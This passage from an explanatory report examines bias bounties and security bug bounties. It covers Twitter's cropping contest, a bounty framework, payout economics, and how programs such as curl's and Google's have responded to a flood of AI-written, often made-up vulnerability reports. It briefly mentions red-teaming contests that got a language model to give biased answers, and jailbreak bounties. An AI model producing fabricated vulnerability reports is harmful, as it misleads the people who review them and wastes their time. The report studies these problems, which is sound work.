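Twitter had partly withdrawn the cropping model three months before the contest and had already published evidence against it. In a 2022 report on bounties for algorithmic harms, the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) argued that this made the model a low-risk choice. AJL also criticised Twitter for not rewarding or recognising the people who had first raised the problem.

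Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible algorithms, welcomed the experiment but called the cropping model relatively unimportant. The systems that choose which posts and adverts people see stayed closed to outsiders. He also thought the prizes were small because companies have less reason to fix bias than security flaws, which can cost them money and bring in regulators. The people a biased algorithm hurts are often not the company's paying customers, and enforcement is weak.

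Paola Lopez, whose 2023 paper Kucenko and colleagues summarise, went further and saw the contest as a way for Twitter to stabilise its own position. Entrants could feed in images and see the scores and crops, but they couldn't clearly see how the model produced them. Twitter could therefore claim to be transparent while collecting unpaid research from many people. About 25 entrants received no money, and most people who try ordinary bug bounties also go unpaid.

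In Twitter's *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021), the organisers said the entries confirmed that the company could not solve algorithmic bias alone. Its own four-month study had concentrated on race and gender, and in a week outsiders added age, disability, body shape and language. According to Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age language and skin tone issues* (2021), the organisers thought the model had learned many of these biases from public eye-tracking data, which other companies could be using too.

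Twitter also said that its goal "was not to identify additional changes we need to make to our product". So the contest is decent evidence that outsiders find biases that staff miss, but it did not test whether a bounty gets a live product fixed. Kulynych also pointed out that an algorithm that spreads clickbait to keep people on a site may be doing what its owner wants, in which case there is no bug for the owner to pay for.

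### Paying for a better model

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposed a bounty that needs no judges and requires entrants to supply a fix. Each entrant submits a rule that identifies a group, along with a new model that makes fewer mistakes on that group. The new model proves that improvement is possible. Without this requirement, an entrant could collect a reward for reporting that a face recognition system does badly on covered faces, even though any system would do badly on them.

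The organiser checks the claim on held-out data, meaning cases that the entrants have never seen. If the gain is real, the system uses the new model for people in the group and the old one for everyone else. Say the group makes up 10% of cases and the new model cuts its error rate from 30% to 20%. Total error then falls by

0.10 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.01, or one percentage point.

If the error rate for everyone else is 10%, the overall rate falls from 12% to 11%. People outside the group are unaffected because their model hasn't changed. A later fix for an overlapping group could undo some of the gain, so the full method adds a step to keep earlier groups' error rates from rising more than slightly.

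The proposed payment is proportional to the drop in total error, which also caps the budget. At $1,000 per percentage point, payments for a model that starts with 12% error cannot exceed $12,000, since error cannot fall below zero. But this favours large groups far more than Twitter's rubric did. Cutting a group's error by ten points would earn $1,000 if the group makes up 10% of cases, but $100 if it makes up 1%.

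There is a statistical reason for caring about size, because a small group leaves few held-out cases to check. Checking is also harder when entrants can keep submitting, since they can learn from each acceptance or rejection and end up fitting the quirks of the held-out data. Globus-Harris and colleagues give a formula for how much data guarantees reliable answers anyway:

*n* ≥ 65 ln(2*U*/*δ*) ÷ *ε*³

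Here *U* is the number of submissions, *δ* the accepted chance of failure, and *ε* the drop in total error that the checker must detect. For 1,000 submissions, a 5% chance of failure and a drop of one percentage point, *n* is about 690 million cases. This is the worst-case figure, and the researchers mention techniques that would cut it about tenfold. But few organisations have even tens of millions of labelled cases to spare, so a real contest would probably have to accept a weaker guarantee.

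The method can't detect a bias that comes from collecting the wrong data. A model may look accurate for a group only because the dataset left out typical members of it. Or it may do badly because nobody recorded the information needed to predict well for that group. No entrant can then build a better model from the same data. If a group's error stays high after many people have tried to lower it, that at least suggests where to collect more data.

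It would also have missed much of what Twitter's entrants found. The cropping model predicted where people look. If viewers look at young, slim faces first, a perfectly accurate model will favour those faces, and no entrant could earn anything by making it more accurate.

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the scheme in an undergraduate class, with 83 students in 36 teams. Teams that combined their own analysis of the data with automated searches did better than those that relied on algorithms alone.

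### Later contests

Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found four organisers besides Twitter. One, Bugcrowd, sells private bias tests, and the other three ran public contests.

| Organiser | Task | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Build a model that labels generated faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Get a language model to give biased answers relevant to the department | $24,000 |
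| Humane Intelligence, 2024 (three contests) | Find gaps in a set of test prompts; detect extremist images; recommend sites for planting trees | About $10,000 each |

The founders of Bias Buccaneers had organised Twitter's contest, and Chowdhury leads Humane Intelligence, so much of the field comes from one team. Most of these contests asked people to build or improve a tool, rather than paying them to find unfair treatment in a product. The Department of Defense's contest was closest to that original idea. It required no coding, and the winner, Keith Hoodlet, showed that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Hoodlet is a security professional, and most of the winners that the survey could identify in other contests also had technical backgrounds. Opening a contest to everyone had not been enough for the people most affected by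 bias to be among the winners.

Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* quotes a forecast by the research firm Forrester that at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022. The survey published in October 2025 still listed Twitter as the only company to have held one for its own AI tool, and Twitter had not held another. The survey covered only public sources in English, so it would have missed a company that hired Bugcrowd to test a model in private.

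Companies have a reason to prefer that, since inviting scrutiny can bring bad publicity. When Twitter invited outsiders to examine a model it had mostly stopped using, NBC News ran the headline "Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamophobic, researchers find."

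## What the payments encourage, and who sorts the reports

A company with good security staff can still gain from a crowd, because people with different skills tend to find different flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) looked for this pattern in 35 public HackerOne programs in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* Each hunter found only a limited number of bugs in any one program, so the total depended mainly on how many people took part. Doubling the number of hunters was associated with about 2.1 times as many bugs found, though this may be partly because programs with more bugs attract more hunters.

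After the rush of the first weeks, the rate of rewarded bugs also fell, roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the number of weeks since launch. By that formula, a program gets about 40% as many bugs in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% as many after a year. Later bugs earned more on average, but not enough to make up for the extra difficulty, so hunters did better by moving to a new program. Reports may therefore stop because hunters have left, even though flaws remain.

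It is less clear how much new programs hurt old ones. Maillart and colleagues found that each launch was associated with at least one fewer report a month for an existing program. But companies may start programs because existing ones are doing well, which makes the effect of a launch hard to isolate. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, tried to avoid this problem by using publicly reported data breaches, which push companies to start programs whatever the state of the market. They found no significant effect. All the programs they studied had started as private ones, which tend to keep a steadier group of hunters, so both results could be right.

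### How much a bigger reward buys

Sridhar and Ng also used HackerOne's records from 2014 to 2020 to estimate how strongly hunters respond to money. (Ng worked for HackerOne.) They estimated that, for the median program, a 1% rise in rewards increases valid reports by 0.1% to 0.2%, which is a price elasticity of supply of 0.1 to 0.2.

That range fits their regression. In the main results, the coefficient on the log of the average bounty is between 0.68 and 0.79, and the median program gets four valid reports a month. If the logs are natural, dividing the coefficient by four gives an elasticity of 0.17 to 0.20. One of their robustness checks gives 0.14.

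At an elasticity of 0.15, doubling every reward multiplies the number of valid reports by

2^0.15 ≈ 1.11

which is an increase of about 11%. This is an expensive way to get more reports. Take a program that pays $367 for each of four reports a month, the medians in the data, and so spends $1,468. After doubling its rewards it pays $734 for each of 4.44 reports, or about $3,260. The extra spending comes to roughly $4,000 for each additional report.

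The calculation leaves out how serious the reported flaws are. If a higher reward brings in one flaw that exposed every customer's records, it may be worth the money even if the number of reports barely rises. Sridhar and Ng had no measure of severity and think they probably underestimated the elasticity as a result. HackerOne's managers told them that newcomers care least about price because they want experience and a reputation, while the best hunters have other options and respond more to higher rewards. The study also counted only valid reports, so it can't show how many bad ones a bigger reward attracts.

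Hunters may also consider what criminals would pay. Finance companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than comparable firms. Some finders might be tempted not to report flaws because stolen bank details are easy to sell, but better defences at banks would also lead to fewer reports.

### The cost of checking

The company pays to have every report checked, whether or not it is valid, and finding a real flaw this way can cost more than the reward for it. Suppose, hypothetically, that each check costs $150. If 20% of reports are valid, the company checks five on average to find one real flaw and spends $750. If 2% are valid, it checks fifty and spends $7,500.

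For the hunter, a report with a 1% chance of earning $500 is worth sending if it costs less than $5 to produce. Few people would spend an afternoon writing one by hand at those odds, but an AI model can write one from a prompt or two. The company still spends $150 checking it.

Public programs received many invalid reports even before AI made the problem worse. Sridhar and Ng cite figures showing that these programs engaged 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but received about ten times as many invalid reports. Before AI, reviewers could treat careful writing as a sign of careful work. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) argues that they no longer can, and that the hard part is now telling whether a well-structured report describes a real flaw.

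It helps when a report includes a demonstration of the bug, but the demonstration also needs checking. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports to 101 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers (code or steps meant to trigger the bug), compared with 5.14% of other reproducers.

### curl stops paying and the reports keep coming

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. From April 2019 its bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then the share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025. At $150 a check, that would have raised the cost of finding each one from under $1,000 to over $3,000. The project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, blamed made-up AI reports,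 worse work by humans, and people who seemed keener to poke holes than to help. curl stopped offering money at the end of January 2026. It was an unusual case at that point, because HackerOne's figures showed no similar surge at other open-source programs such as Ruby and Node.

Few reports came in at first, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which may have put people off. On 1 March it went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and 15 to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities again. Ending the rewards had not kept people away for long. It may have discouraged the worst reports, but AI models were also improving over the same months, and curl's experience doesn't show how much each contributed.

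Accurate reports were also hard to keep up with. According to Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), each report takes hours to days of work, and better reports take longer. For a time that month, curl received about ten new reports a day. At four hours each, a single day's reports would take one person 40 hours, a full working week.

Much of this effort goes into deciding whether a mistake in the code endangers anyone. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl received 45 supposed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's free scanning service, OSS Scanner, confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The 36 were worth fixing, but they didn't need private handling, a formal advisory or a warning to everyone who uses curl.

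On 26 October, curl began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, and kept only high and critical ones private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity, so curl has given up coordinated disclosure for most of its vulnerabilities. It did this because it lacks the staff to handle them all in private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that more people will share the work, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to use each flaw.

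### GitHub, Intel and Google

The code-hosting service GitHub kept paying but split its program into a public tier and a permanent invite-only tier. GitHub (2026) cited a growing queue and a wish to cut noise. From 27 July it cut public rewards by at least half at every severity, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw that had earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more now earns a fixed $10,000 in the public tier and $30,000 or more in the invite-only tier.

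Intel went further in mid-September and replaced its paid program, which had offered between $500 and $100,000, with an unpaid disclosure program. Antipov (2026) blames AI in the headline of *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* but acknowledges in the text that Intel gave no reason. The new program had received 25 reports by 29 September, so some people will report flaws without pay, but it is unclear whether anyone will still spend months studying Intel's chips.

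On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. It still accepts some of them through its cloud program, and has promised an update in early 2027. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" were not valid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It suggested that researchers turn to another Google program that pays for security improvements to the code. Someone still has to review each improvement, but the finder has done some of the repair work.

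Google's account seems to conflict with curl's. Three weeks later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had practically vanished since the spring. The difference may be that Google was still paying and curl was not, so a report unlikely to be valid was still worth sending to Google but no longer to curl. This is only a guess, because the two also maintain very different software.

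### Why payouts can still rise

Other figures suggest the opposite. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), the chief executive, Kara Sprague, says payouts to researchers rose 26% year on year in the first half of 2026 and grew faster still in the third quarter. HackerOne sells bounty programs and has an interest in presenting them as healthy, but it can count payouts. In November OpenAI raised its rewards for conventional security flaws. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of its medium, high and critical ranges more than quadrupled on average. The top base reward stayed at $100,000, but new bonuses can raise it to $172,000.

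Total payouts can rise while many programs cut their rewards, if routine flaws earn less and rare ones earn more. For example, a platform might pay $500 each for 100 routine flaws and $10,000 each for five rare ones, or $100,000 in all. If the routine reward halves and the rare one doubles, the total for the same flaws rises to $125,000, but anyone who finds only routine flaws earns half as much.

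HackerOne's numbers loosely fit this. Antipov notes that the platform's report volume grew 76% in the year to March 2026, while the useful share stayed about the same. If payouts had grown 26% over the same period, the average payment per report would have dropped by about 28%, but this is a rough indication because the periods don't match exactly. Sprague expects it to become harder to earn money from routine, pattern-based findings. In HackerOne's survey, 68% of researchers said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. Sprague says AI is still less reliable with flaws such as a refund process that someone can abuse, because spotting them means understanding how the business is supposed to work.

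OpenAI's increase fits less well, since it covered medium flaws as well as critical ones. A company that keeps releasing new products may simply need more people to look at them.

Routine finds lose value partly because several people now find the same flaw. Anthropic gave this increase in rediscovery as a reason for its decision to give 30 days' notice instead of 90 before publishing serious flaws in other people's software, starting in January 2027 (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). Criminals can rediscover a flaw too, so the software's owner has more reason to fix it quickly, even though it has less reason to pay well for any single report.

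Rediscovery also reduces the benefit of having many hunters. Sprague argues that adding more AI models may not bring as much variety as adding more people, because developers train the models on similar data. If a thousand hunters all run the same model on the same code, they may find only as many flaws as a much smaller number of independent hunters would.

### The terms researchers accept

The simplest way to cut bad reports is to let fewer people send them. Private, invite-only programs already made up 79% of HackerOne's total in the latest count Sridhar and Ng could find. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict their continuing jailbreak bounties to people they have accepted. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), by the security firm Trail of Bits, asks how anyone can earn an invitation without first having a chance to build a reputation. A public tier like GitHub's gives newcomers a way in, though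 it pays a third of the top reward or less. Invite-only programs also lose some of the variety that justified using a crowd.

If a researcher signs a nondisclosure agreement and then finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, the agreement may stop him from warning the other companies. The developer that receives the report may not warn them either. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. Of the 12 reporting systems they compared, nine allowed public disclosure and only three let people report anonymously. The curl project aims to publish every report, including the wrong ones, once it has dealt with them, so outsiders can judge its decisions.

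Some researchers don't report flaws because they fear legal trouble. In a survey of 1,698 leading HackerOne researchers that Sridhar and Ng cite, nearly a quarter had held back a vulnerability because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared liability. Testing AI adds further legal risks. The US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute good-faith security research, but that may not include testing a chatbot for bias or dangerous medical advice. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a person who saves the picture as proof may be committing a crime, and no company can waive that.

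FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, deals with some of this. It first asks whether a flaw involves child abuse material and, if so, directs the finder to the right authorities instead of accepting the evidence. Other reports need only six answers. The finder can stay anonymous, keep the report private, or send it to several developers and public databases at once. But the form can't make a company reply, pay or refrain from suing, and its designers still call legal safe harbour essential. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It could also add to the work of checking reports. At $150 a check, one mistaken report sent to ten companies costs them $1,500 in total, although the standard format should make each check quicker.

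A safe harbour protects only people who follow the rules, and the company and the researcher may disagree about whether the researcher did. Under most bounties the company would decide, even though it is a party to the dispute.

### Bounties and contracted red-teaming

The alternative is to hire red-teamers under contract and pay for their time even if they find nothing. Bounty hunters go unpaid when they find nothing, which is part of why bounties compare well with the cost of hiring staff. That risk also pushes hunters towards targets where they expect to find flaws quickly, and away from difficult parts of a system where a month's work may well turn up nothing.

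Some programs soften this by paying for effort. Google pays some established hunters a retainer, with bonuses for what they find. Trail of Bits discussed a proposal to make bounties exclusive, raise the reward with each valid report, and give talented researchers grants even if they find no bugs. It saw little difference between this and hiring a consulting firm for a code audit. Trail of Bits sells such audits, but the comparison is fair because a company that picks the testers and pays for their time again bears most of the risk that they find nothing.

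A bounty normally records what people reported but not the hours they spent finding nothing, whereas a contract can require testers to list what they examined, how they did it and what they left out. A company can keep better records of a bounty if it hosts the testing itself, as Anthropic did when it counted the chats in its public jailbreak round.

These records affect how much a company can learn from silence. Suppose a payment system has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a competent tester would find that flaw 80% of the time. If a contractor examines the system and finds nothing, the chance that it contains the flaw falls to

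(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

Under a bounty, the company may not know whether anybody looked. Say there is a one in four chance that one competent hunter did. A flaw would then go unreported with probability 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8, and hearing nothing lowers the chance only to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

If nobody tested the payment system, the chance stays at 50% under either arrangement. But a contractor can report that it wasn't tested, and the company can then send someone to check it.

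A contractor's team is small, though, and its work ends on an agreed date. A bounty can keep bringing in people with other skills each time the product changes. Maillart and colleagues recommend pointing hunters to major updates, and perhaps temporarily raising rewards for them, because new code gives hunters new flaws to find.
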